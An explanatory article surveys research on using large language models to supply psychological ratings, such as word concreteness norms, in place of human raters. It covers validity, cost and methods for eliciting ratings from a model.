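# Using language models in place of human judgements in psychology

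## Human ratings and what it means to replace them

In psychology, a rating is a number that a person gives an item on a stated scale, such as how concrete the word "table" is from 1 to 5, or how wrong it is to steal a parking space. Psychologists and cognitive scientists use average ratings to choose materials for their experiments, and often as data in their own right. Since about 2022, some have put the same questions to large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it and that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. How well a model can stand in for human raters depends on what the ratings are about and what the researcher wants them for.

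### How people rate a word

In early 2013, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman set out to have people rate how concrete some 63,000 English words and phrases are, a project reported in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The instructions described a concrete word as one whose meaning a person can experience through the senses or through action, and can best explain by pointing or demonstrating, such as explaining "sweet" by having someone eat sugar. An abstract word, such as "justice", needs other words to explain it. Raters typed a number from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), or N if they did not know the word well enough to rate it.

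Each rater worked through a list of 300 words. Ten extra words at the start, including "shirt" and "infinity", showed raters the full range of the scale, and 29 control words scattered through the list helped to identify people who were ignoring the instructions. Raters took about 14 minutes per list and earned 75 cents. The researchers sought thirty raters per list, then excluded non-native speakers, people who gave every word the same number, and people whose ratings barely correlated with anyone else's. In 149 cases a rater had apparently used the scale backwards, so the researchers reversed the scores. Most words ended up with at least 25 ratings. The published figure for each word is the mean of its ratings, and psychologists call the full set of these means norms.

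A mean rating can hide disagreement among raters. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, describes how people rate words for concreteness. "Apple" is easy to rate high because raters have seen, touched, smelled and tasted apples, and "serendipity" is easy to rate low. But "deed" may bring to mind a property document or a heroic act. If fifteen of thirty raters think of the document and answer 5, and the other fifteen think of the act and answer 1, the mean is 3, which nobody chose. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings typically lie from the mean, shows this disagreement. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 in this example, about the most that a five-point scale allows. Pollock found that nearly all the nouns in the middle of the concreteness scale had a wide spread of this sort.

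None of these judgements requires calculation or expert training. In *Concreteness norms for 1,659 French words*, Bonin, Méot and Bugaiska (2018) told raters to answer spontaneously and said there were no right or wrong responses. For *The Glasgow Norms*, Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018) collected ratings of 5,553 English words on nine scales, and 78 per cent of the responses came between 0.6 and 3 seconds after the word appeared. Intuitive knowledge here means whatever people can judge this readily, whether about words, objects, other people, causes, or right and wrong. The only standard for a rating of "deed" is how other people judge the word, so a model's rating can be right or wrong only about human judgement.

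### What norms are for

Researchers most often use word ratings to control for one property of words while studying another. Bonin and colleagues give an example from memory research. People remember words for animate beings better than words for objects, and some psychologists argue that this advantage evolved because animals and other people mattered more to our ancestors' survival. But people also remember concrete words better than abstract ones, so if the animate words in an experiment happen to be more concrete, concreteness may explain the result instead. To rule this out, the researcher needs animate and object word lists that match on concreteness, which requires a concreteness rating for every candidate word.

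Norms also provide evidence about how children learn words. Iconicity is the degree to which a word's form resembles its meaning, as "slurp" sounds like slurping. In *Iconicity in English and Spanish and Its Relation to Lexical Category*, Perry, Perlman and Lupyan (2015) asked native speakers to rate about 600 words in the two languages, and found that the words children learn earlier tend to be more iconic. This is relevant to theories that resemblance helps children begin to learn a word. Faulty ratings would do more damage here than in the memory experiment, where they are only a precaution, because iconicity ratings are one of the two variables in the finding.

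### Correlation, reliability and validity

Researchers mostly compare two sets of ratings using a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is near 1 when items that are high in one set are high in the other, near 0 when the two sets have no such relation, and negative when items that are high in one set tend to be low in the other. Concreteness and the age at which people learn a word correlate at −0.32 across the 9,916 words in *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge*, so people tend to learn more concrete words earlier, with many exceptions.

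The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, written *r*, takes each item's distance from the average of its own set. With x for the ratings in one set and y for those in the other, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The rank (Spearman) correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the ratings and ignores how far apart the ratings are. Here are five words with their mean human ratings from Brysbaert and colleagues, beside the ratings of an imaginary model.

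| Word | Human mean (1–5) | Imaginary model | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| grate | 4.82 | 4.9 | 1 |
| sailing | 4.17 | 4.8 | 2 |
| atom | 3.34 | 4.7 | 3 |
| myth | 2.17 | 4.6 | 4 |
| deafening | 1.41 | 1.0 | 5 |

The model and people rank the words in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is only 0.75, because the model gives similar ratings to four words that people spread across most of the scale. A constant error affects neither correlation, so a model that rated every word exactly half a point too high would still get 1 on both.

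Reliability is how stable a set of ratings is when someone repeats the measurement. A quick test is to split the raters in two and correlate the two halves' means. Bonin and colleagues did this with their odd-numbered and even-numbered participants and got correlations between .80 and .96, depending on the property. Ten to fifteen raters usually suffice to push reliability above .9, according to Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide to producing norms with language models. (Inter-rater agreement, which is how closely individual raters agree with one another, is the usual yardstick for a model.)

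Ratings are valid if they measure what researchers take them to measure, and even highly reliable ratings may not. The 2013 concreteness ratings correlated at .92 with a much older set, which Brysbaert and colleagues took as a sign of both reliability and validity. Yet their instructions had asked raters to consider all the senses, and "deafening" still scored 1.41, close to the abstract end. In a separate study that asked how strongly people experience the word's meaning by hearing, it scored 5.00, the maximum. The raters seem to have thought mostly of sight and touch, as raters had done decades before, so the ratings are stable but don't quite measure what the instructions described.

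Outside evidence can also support ratings, even ones that sound like guesswork. Adults asked to recall when they learned various words gave an average age of 8.6 years for concrete words and 11.3 for abstract ones. *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?* compares these ratings with records of the words that toddlers actually produce. In those records, which cover a much smaller and earlier vocabulary, concrete words appear at about 20 months and abstract ones at about 26. In both cases, abstract words come roughly 30 per cent later.

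When a language model replaces human raters, its ratings are valid to the extent that they match human judgements. A model that gave an item the same rating every time would be perfectly reliable, but its ratings could still differ from the ones people give.

### What ratings cost

The case for using a model starts with the cost of human ratings. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, imagines a researcher who wants ten judgements for each of 40,000 words, or 400,000 in total. At five seconds each, these would take about 556 hours and cost at least $4,000 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. If the researcher had to discard a quarter of the answers as careless, the cost would rise to about $5,400.

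This pays for ratings of one property, or dimension, such as concreteness. Some norms cover eleven dimensions of sensory and bodily experience. Rating the same 40,000 words on all eleven would take 4.4 million judgements and, on Trott's assumptions, cost about $44,000. Rating words in context would take even more judgements. "Market" has more to do with smell in "fish market" than in "stock market", and a word can appear in endless phrases, so no published set of norms could cover them all.

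The $4,000 is an estimate based on a wage that Trott assumes. The raters of 2013 earned well under that, about $3.20 an hour, and Scott and colleagues paid £6 an hour or gave students course credit. Trott spent about $320 to obtain some 32,000 ratings from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A single human judgement of each item at minimum wage would have cost nearly the same, so the saving came from needing one answer per item where a human study needs ten or more. The saving has since grown. Conde and colleagues write that a model can rate the 100,000 most interesting words of a language within a few hours at very low cost. They also point out that people give about 1,000 ratings an hour online, which makes a human sample of moderate size cheap as well. Cost is therefore a strong reason to use a model for a whole dictionary, but not for sixty words.

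### What a language model is

During training, a language model receives a string such as "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. After many rounds, the weights carry a good deal of information about grammar and about which words go together. Developers then tune the model by training it on examples of questions and answers and by adjusting the weights based on people's judgements of which outputs are appropriate. This tuning is why a chatbot will answer a request for a number from 1 to 5 instead of continuing the sentence. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, describe a further stage in newer "reasoning" models,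 which developers reward for sound reasoning or for answers that can be checked. If a model learns only from text, its rating of "apple" derives from what people have written and whatever the tuning added, not from seeing or eating apples.

### Extending norms, rating stimuli, taking the participants' place

Researchers have at least three different things in mind when they talk of putting a model in place of people.

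One way to replace human ratings is to extend a set of norms. People rate some of the words, the model rates the rest, and researchers use the human ratings to check the model's. Psychologists tried this long before chatbots, using statistical models that predicted a word's rating from the words that appear near it in large collections of text. Those methods mostly handled single words, whereas a large language model can also rate whole phrases such as "fish market" and "stock market".

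A language model can also replace the people who rate a study's stimuli. Suppose a psychologist writes two hundred new sentences for a reading experiment and must make sure that the two halves of the set are equally concrete. No published norms cover those sentences, so the psychologist would usually pay a separate group of people to rate them before the experiment starts. If a model rates them instead, the experiment's results still come from human participants, but bad ratings can introduce an uncontrolled difference into the design.

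The boldest use of a model is to replace the participants, so that the researcher draws conclusions about human minds from the model's answers alone. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues raised this possibility in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* in July 2023, after they were surprised to find that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, gave moral judgements very close to the human average. They still concluded that human participants were "safe for now". They expected models to do best where a situation's obvious features drive the judgement, such as whether an act was intentional, and worse where intuitions compete, as when loyalty to a team conflicts with good sportsmanship. They thought models would suit long, dull questionnaires but be of little use for studying littering or gestures. Models might also help researchers try out half-formed ideas, pilot questions, or look for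 corroboration after collecting human data. But they expected models to mostly approximate Western speakers of English, and said that any one model can act as only a single participant, since it tends to collapse the variety of human opinion into one answer.

That leaves open which judgements a model can supply, and Trott sets out two ways to decide. The empirical way is to trust a model wherever its ratings match people's. Anyone can measure this agreement, but it doesn't answer the critic who holds that a system built from text is the wrong kind of thing to ask about, say, morality. The other way is to decide in advance which judgements language alone could plausibly inform, and to reject a model's ratings for the rest, however closely they match people's. This addresses the critic's objection, but nobody has agreed on which judgements qualify. Iconicity is hard to classify because judging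 it requires a word's form as well as its meaning, and a model gets no explicit record of form. There is some empirical support for this doubt about iconicity. Osaka University's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026) describes a model whose ratings agreed closely with people's on concreteness but differed substantially on iconicity.

Trott prefers to speak of augmenting human data, for example by collecting five human judgements per word instead of ten and combining them with the model's. Conde and colleagues had much more experience to draw on when they wrote in July 2026, but they still advise against going further. They recommend checking the procedure against human ratings before publishing a model's norms. If no ratings exist for the property in question, they recommend that researchers collect them for at least several hundred words.

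## Testing language models with experiments made for people

Conde and colleagues treat a language model as a tool for predicting how people respond, and advise researchers to check the model's norms against several hundred human ratings. Other researchers give a model psychologists' questions to learn about the model itself. Both kinds of study can use the same prompt and get the same answer, so it is easy to mistake evidence about a model for evidence about people.

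Hagendorff, Dasgupta, Binz and colleagues use the term "machine psychology" for studying language models with experiments that psychologists designed for people. *Machine Psychology* (2023) sets out the aims and methods. Researchers treat the model as a participant and look for abilities and patterns of behaviour that ordinary benchmarks miss. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to score and rank models. The score shows how often a model is right, but seldom why. A psychology experiment compares conditions that differ in one respect, so if the answers change, that difference is probably the cause.

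Much of the recommended practice is meant to keep researchers from misreading a model's answers. Classic experiments appear in many textbooks and websites, so a model may reproduce a published answer from its training data, a problem called contamination. To avoid this, researchers should write new versions of each task that keep the structure but change the wording. They should also use many different prompts, since any single one may produce an odd answer for an incidental reason. The scoring method needs careful choice, as does the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary from run to run. Even then, performance is an uncertain guide to competence, since a model can fail a task because the prompt was unclear or pass it by picking up on a superficial cue.

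Some psychologists, including Ulakci et al. (2025) in *Towards a psychology of machines*, define machine psychology more broadly, so that it also covers using models to learn about people.

### Three conclusions from the same answer

In *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, Ong (2024) sorts this research by the conclusions researchers draw from it. One example is the famous Linda problem, in which many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, made the same error.

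A researcher might conclude only that GPT-3 makes this mistake, an approach Ong calls "GPT-ology". Another might treat GPT-3 as a computational model of the mind and conclude that someone could learn the error from the statistics of language alone. A third might take GPT-3's answer as a sample of what people would say, a practice known as silicon sampling, and conclude that people make the error too.

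Each conclusion has its own weakness. Findings about a particular model may no longer hold after the company updates it, and researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment on the old version. Where the model serves as a theory of the mind, a success is more informative than a failure. When a model trained only on text can do something, this shows that text is enough to learn it from, but a failure doesn't show that text is insufficient, because a later model may succeed. Silicon sampling assumes that the model has absorbed what people know and think, and that the right prompt will bring out the answers of the people being studied. Ong considers both assumptions very strong. It is also unclear whether a model's answer resembles one person's or the average of many. This matters less for norms, such as the mean concreteness of "deed", because the researcher wants an average anyway.

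### From a match to a mechanism

Claims that a model can replace people often combine three steps.

1. The model's answers match people's on the items that researchers tested.
2. So they will match on new items.
3. So the model works as people do.

To show that a model's answers match people's on the tested items, researchers need human answers to the same items and some assurance that the model did not get those answers from its training data.

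A model that matches people's answers on tested items can be expected to match them on new items only if the new items resemble the tested ones in whatever affects the model's answers. Good agreement on five hundred common nouns is weak evidence of agreement on slang, and weaker evidence of agreement on whole sentences. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that even Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, can stop matching people's answers when a scenario is reworded so that its meaning changes. The people and the period matter too, since agreement with American raters in 2013 doesn't guarantee agreement with Indian raters in 2026.

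The hardest claim to support is that a model produces its answers by the same process as people. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) explains that matching answers don't imply matching processes, just as a digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time by different means. A researcher would have to show at least that the model makes errors where people do and that its answers shift when theirs do. Evidence about the model's internal processing would also help.

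Researchers who only want a model to predict ratings don't need the claim about mechanism, as long as the match with human ratings extends to the forty thousand words in question. Knowing how the model produces its ratings would still be useful, because it might show in advance which words the model will get wrong.

### When models stopped making human mistakes

Even when a model's answers are known to match people's, the next version's answers may not. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used the cognitive reflection test, whose problems each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one of the paper's versions, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. Asked the price of the rice cooker, many people subtract $40 from $200 and say $160. The correct answer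 is $80, since the food processor then costs $120.

Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote fifty new variants of each of three such problems, 150 in total, so that the models could not repeat a published solution. They also wrote fifty semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have gills. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) gave the intuitive wrong answer to 86.7 per cent of the 150 reflection problems and the correct answer to 5.3 per cent. Its successors mostly answered correctly, and across all 200 tasks ChatGPT got 79.5 per cent right and GPT-4 got 97 per cent.

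Lack of knowledge does not explain GPT-3's errors. It answered follow-up questions about the relevant facts correctly for every semantic illusion. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from problems like the one about the rice cooker, which is the phrase that tempts people to subtract, GPT-3 solved all of them. (The change also makes the problems easier, so it doesn't prove that GPT-3 and people go wrong in the same way.)

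For the published version, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, added 455 human participants. Their figures for the models differ somewhat from the earlier ones. On the 150 reflection problems they found:

| | Intuitive wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
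| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 15% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The models became worse substitutes for people as they got better at the problems. GPT-3 was already a poor substitute because it made the typical mistake far more often than people did, but a psychologist who used it would at least have learned which mistake to expect. A psychologist who used GPT-4 would have concluded that people hardly ever go wrong on problems that most of them fail.

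Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 avoids the mistake only because it writes out its reasoning, as a person might on a notepad. They told it to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. Its intuitive errors rose from 0 to 10 per cent, still far below the human rate of 55 per cent.

More recent models still make some human-like errors. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a logic puzzle in which people tend to look only for confirming evidence, the models were more accurate than a human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But when the models judged how common certain kinds of word are, their answers showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.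 Researchers therefore can't assume that a capable model either has or lacks a given human bias.

The risk that a model's answers will differ from people's is greatest on questions with a correct answer that people tend to miss, because developers train models to be accurate. If a psychologist wants to know how dangerous people believe sharks are, a model whose answer reflects accident statistics may do worse than one whose answer doesn't. Concreteness ratings carry less of this risk because they have no correct answer apart from human judgement.

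### Predicting what people remember

Researchers can also compare a model's ratings with people's behaviour. Ulakci et al. compared them with people's memory for 45 garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation and then force a correction. In "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", most readers first take the wine to be what Bill drinks. Each garden-path sentence followed either a sentence that fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or one that did not ("Bill likes to play golf"). The researchers had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how related the two sentences were and how memorable the garden-path sentence was. They collected 100 responses for each pair, 9,000 in all.

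Then 85 people each read 22 pairs of sentences, 11 of which had a fitting first sentence, and rated how related the two sentences in each pair were. In a surprise test afterwards, they saw 44 garden-path sentences without any context and said which ones they had read before. They recognised sentences better when they had first read them after a fitting context, and the effect was moderate (Cohen's *d* = 0.62, where 0 means no difference).

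GPT-4 had likewise given higher memorability ratings to sentences in a fitting context. The result held when the researchers asked about "recognizability" instead, with mean ratings of 2.67 for fitting contexts and 1.00 for unfitting ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering the original memorability question, gave mean ratings of 5.80 and 4.90, respectively. When the context did not fit, people found a sentence easier to remember if it was slightly more related to the context, and GPT-4 rated such sentences as more memorable. When the context did fit, extra relatedness made less difference for both people and GPT-4.

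The models thus predicted the direction of a real effect on memory before anyone had tested the participants. But many people could probably have made the same prediction from the two sentences about Bill. The ratings were less informative about individual sentences. In the unfitting condition, GPT-4 gave a recognizability of 1 almost every time (the standard deviation was 0.02), so those ratings barely distinguished one sentence from another. The main analyses check whether the model's data and people's data show the same pattern, not whether people best remembered the sentences that GPT-4 rated highest. The sentences were also probably in the training data.

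Later work suggests that this gap matters. In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, Huff and Ulakci (2025) again used pairs with a garden-path sentence, and asked people and models to predict how well people would remember the material. People's own predictions, which psychologists call judgements of learning, forecast their memory, but none of the models tested predicted it comparably well.

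*To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that models' memorability ratings for single words had almost no correlation with how well people remember those words, even when the prompt included a few examples. After further training on human memory scores, the models accounted for 53 to 59 per cent of the variation between words, compared with 28 per cent for simple measures such as a word's frequency and number of meanings. So the models had access to information that predicts memory, but asking them for a rating did not elicit it.

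### Objections of principle

Some critics think that no amount of agreement would justify replacing people. In *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, Lin lists six fallacies behind the idea, including equating text prediction with human intelligence and speaking of a model as if it had a mind. In Lin's view, a model has no experience of the world, no beliefs and no wish to communicate. Someone who types "Mao Zedong was" gets a likely continuation, which is not an opinion about Mao.

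A psychologist who asks a language model how concrete the word "deed" is wants to know what people would answer, and the model can predict their answers without having opinions of its own. Its lack of experience matters if it makes the predictions worse, as it might for smells or textures. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's answers with human ratings.

Lin also objects to treating agreement between models and people as an explanation of human thought. This objection doesn't apply to researchers who only want numbers for a list of words.

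In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) traces the disagreement to two older questions in the philosophy of science. The first is what makes one thing a scientific model of another. Some philosophers hold that the two must share relevant properties, as a scale model of a bridge shares its shape with the bridge. On this view, a language model would have to resemble the mind in some relevant way. Others hold that a model only needs to let scientists draw good conclusions about its target.

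The other question is whether scientists may rely on a language model's computations, which nobody can follow from start to finish. A sceptic will say that a model can reach the right result by faulty steps. Reliabilists answer that a good record of predictions is enough to justify relying on it. This answer suits norms well, because researchers can check the model's predictions against human ratings, but a good record supports only predictions about similar items. Flórez Sánchez considers language models useful for exploration, as long as researchers combine them with other methods.

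A test made for people may measure something different in a language model, or nothing at all. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that even when psychologists take a questionnaire from one group of people to another, they check that it still measures the same thing. This property is called measurement invariance.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for a similar failure in twelve chat-tuned models. They gave the models personality questionnaires and then tasks in which the same traits predict people's behaviour, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The exception was Qwen3 235B, a large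 Chinese model, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction. Prompting a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score but barely changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses a questionnaire to describe a model's personality. They matter less for norms, where researchers use the model's answer about "table" to estimate what people think of tables, not to describe the model.

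Lin's remaining objections concern whose answers a model gives and what those answers can replace. Developers build models to outperform people, train them on text in which Western, educated and young writers are over-represented, and then adjust them to be helpful and accurate. Lin therefore sees no reason to assume that the resulting model will resemble an average human. This is a good argument against assuming a resemblance, but researchers can test for one on a given dimension and in a given population.

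Lin adds that telling a model to answer as "a Black woman" treats a varied group as if its members were alike, and recommends fuller descriptions of a person's circumstances. Norming studies can avoid this problem by not assigning the model an identity, although its ratings may still reflect some people's judgements more than others'.

The objection most relevant to norms is that researchers need human data to know whether a model's answers hold for people, and collecting those data seems to defeat the purpose of using a model. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, give the example of a new moral scenario that nobody has asked people about. If the model's answer is surprising, the researcher can't tell without a human study whether people would share it or whether the model has reacted to some irrelevant detail.

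There is a good reply to Harding and colleagues' point when a researcher needs a large set of norms. Human ratings of a few hundred words can show how far off the model's ratings of similar words tend to be, so the researcher need not collect human ratings for all forty thousand. How the researcher uses the human sample also matters. Jessica Hullman, introducing work with David Broska and others in *Validating language models as study participants*, distinguishes checks meant to show that simulated and human answers are interchangeable from methods that meet the requirements for valid estimates. But Harding and colleagues' point still holds when a study depends on a single new scenario, because there is no large set of similar items to which the human sample could be applied.

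They also doubt that models can help pilot a questionnaire, because a system built to process text will not have the same trouble understanding it as people do. That now looks too sweeping. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 46.8 per cent on comprehension of garden-path sentences, against 93.7 per cent on other difficult structures. To be useful for piloting, however, a model would have to misread the same questions that people misread, and low accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

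Harding and colleagues' last argument is that a model's training text comes from the past, while moral views change, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. Developers can retrain a model on new views only after people have written them down. The argument is much weaker for judgements of how concrete the word "table" is, which are unlikely to change in a decade. Even on moral questions, Harding and colleagues give a model's answer some weight. If GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, they take that as slight evidence that some people would agree.

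## How a rating is obtained from a language model

The way a researcher obtains ratings from a model affects how closely they match human ratings. The researcher writes a prompt, decides whether to show the model one item at a time or a whole list, chooses a temperature and a number of runs, and turns each reply into a number.

### Adapting the instructions

Most researchers start from the instructions that human raters received. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, reused the questions from two large rating studies and added an instruction to answer only with the number. Their question about taste asks to what extent one experiences the word "by tasting", on a scale from 0 (no experience with that sense) to 5 (a great deal). Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, did the same with 687 metaphors in English and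 Italian. They cut practical details such as which key to press, but otherwise kept the wording so that the models and people would answer the same question.

The direction of the scale also needs checking. In one set of English norms for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), raters used a scale from 1 (excited) to 9 (calm), but the published figures are reversed, so higher numbers mean more excitement. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, gave ten models the raters' version and then subtracted each rating from 10. Without that step, a model that agreed perfectly with the raters would have appeared to give the opposite ratings.

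The instructions that work for people are not always the best prompt. Conde and colleagues compared several prompts on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using 2,545 English words whose familiarity people had already rated. A one-line request that did not explain familiarity gave the worst ratings. The best prompt defined the term and gave three examples on a seven-point scale: "imam" at 2, "theology" at 4 and "fridge" at 7. Such examples show the model how much of the scale to use, as the ten extra words at the start of each list did for Brysbaert and colleagues' raters. Removing the colon and quotation marks that set the word apart from the rest of the prompt lowered the rank correlation with human ratings by .12.

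A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one that best matches human ratings may have picked one that did well by chance. Conde and colleagues therefore suggest setting aside some human ratings and using them only after the prompt is final.

### One word at a time or a list

Researchers who use a model's programming interface can send each word in a separate query, so that no earlier word affects its rating. In a chat window, earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, and the company that runs the chat may add hidden instructions.

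Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, ran an experiment both ways. They asked GPT-3.5 to complete sentences about people with invented names, such as "Although Pelcra was sick". With many sentences in one conversation, the model used feminine pronouns for 64 per cent of names like Pelcra and 34 per cent of names like Pelcrad. With one sentence per conversation, the figures were 68 and 8 per cent. (The instructions also differed slightly.)

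Having the model rate items in a list saves money because the researcher sends the instructions only once for the whole list. But the saving is small for word ratings. Conde and colleagues estimated that rating 100,000 words one by one with GPT-4o-mini cost $2.19 in 2025.

When a model rates items in a list, its ratings depend partly on the other items in the list. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models give 2,000 Yelp reviews between one and five stars, in random batches of 25. When they reshuffled the batches, the rating changed for 16 to 21 per cent of the reviews, mostly by one star. On more ambiguous judgements, such as whether an online comment was harmful or a student's answer correct, 11 to 22 per cent of the decisions changed, although overall agreement with human labels was almost the same as when the models judged each item alone. Larger models changed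 6 to 15 per cent of these decisions. Good overall agreement with people is therefore no evidence that the individual ratings are independent of one another.

Lists can also change how a model uses the scale. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. In curves fitted to the ratings of gpt-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, doubling a sum made the rating only about 12 to 15 per cent stronger when each sum had its own prompt, but 83 to 97 per cent stronger when all the sums were in one prompt. Separate prompts made the ratings independent but not more human-like, since the ratings levelled off much faster than the standard estimate of how people value money, which comes from people's choices.

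Earlier items do not always shift a model's answers in the same direction. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6 per cent right after an acceptance. Up to about half of this gap could arise without any influence from the previous decision, because the other 29 proposals are slightly better on average when the one left out is a rejected proposal. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found the opposite effect in twelve models, using conversations in which nine in ten earlier answers were the same. A run of "no" answers made another "no" more likely, and one-sided histories shifted the models' answers by about five percentage points on average.

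An item's position in a list can also affect its rating. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) found that Anthropic's Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave passages in a list far lower scores than the same passages rated alone, except at the very front of the list. GPT-4o's scores stayed close to those it gave passages rated alone. Because these effects vary so much, no standard correction will work for every model and task.

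Conde and colleagues suggest having the model rate the list in two different orders and correlating the two sets of ratings. As a guideline from their experience, a correlation below about 0.96 means that the ratings probably depend on earlier items, or else that they vary too little for a reliable comparison. The correlation can be high even if rating the words in a list lowers every rating by half a point, but the researcher can catch a constant error like this by also rating some of the words in separate queries. Xie and Alanwar found a lasting difference between batched and single-item decisions on the ambiguous tasks, where the majority decision from fifteen random batches differed from the single-item decision for 8.4 to 17.8 per cent of items.

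Asking about several properties in one prompt can also change the scores. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that models' scores on many criteria shifted, mostly by small to moderate amounts, when one prompt included all the criteria. A researcher who wants ratings of both concreteness and arousal should therefore ask for them in separate prompts.

### Turning the reply into a number

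At temperature 0, the software always picks the word or number that the model gives the highest probability. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 0.2 appears about one time in five.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a study easier to repeat, although small differences remain because the processors can do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently. Researchers can instead run the same query several times at a higher temperature and average the ratings, which brought them slightly closer to people's ratings in Kriegmair and Wulff's study.

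If the interface reveals the probabilities, the researcher can get an average from a single query. Each number on the scale, k, counts in proportion to its probability, p:

rating = Σ (k × p)

Mangiaterra and colleagues give the example of the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery", which they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to rate.

| Answer | Probability | Answer × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
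| 2 | 0.768 | 1.536 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.585 |
| Total | 1.000 | 2.158 |

The probability-weighted rating is 2.158, where the single likeliest answer is 2. (Interfaces usually report the logarithms of the probabilities, so the researcher has to convert them first. If the available probabilities add up to less than 1, the researcher also divides the result by their sum.)

A weighted rating can separate items that would get the same whole-number answer. Suppose that for another metaphor the model gives 1 a probability of 0.35, 2 a probability of 0.60 and 3 a probability of 0.05. The most likely answer is again 2, but the weighted rating is 1.70, because 1 is more probable than 3. Whole-number answers on a five-point scale sort forty thousand words into only five groups, while human norms make finer distinctions because they are averages. In Conde and colleagues' familiarity tests, weighting raised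 the correlation with human ratings by up to .10 for GPT-4o-mini and by .30 for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta.

Weighting works best when the model can write the whole rating as one unit, as GPT-4o can with any whole number up to 999. A rating such as 4.25 takes several units, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of units. Asking for decimals may not help. Conde and colleagues note that in a study of the ages at which people learn words, GPT-4o preferred whole numbers even after being told that it could use decimals.

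The researcher also has to check that every word received a rating. Conde and colleagues have seen models skip words, both taboo and ordinary ones. In an automated study, a skipped word could cause every later rating to be matched to the wrong word. Asking the model to repeat each word along with its rating makes these gaps easy to find, but it can make the ratings slightly worse.

### Stable ratings can still be wrong

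In June 2025, Mangiaterra and colleagues collected all their metaphor ratings twice, in independent sessions. They used three OpenAI models through the programming interface at temperature 0, and also used one of them, GPT-4o-mini, through the ChatGPT window. The rank correlations between sessions were 0.97 to 0.99 for the programming interface and 0.66 to 0.91 for the chat window, where users could not set the temperature.

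GPT-3.5-turbo's familiarity ratings for the Italian metaphors correlated at 0.98 between sessions but at only 0.20 with people's ratings, so checking repeatability alone would not have revealed that they were a poor substitute for human ratings. When GPT-4o-mini rated how easily 50 English metaphors call up a mental picture, its ratings from the chat window were less stable than those from the programming interface, but closer to people's.

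### Fine-tuning on human ratings

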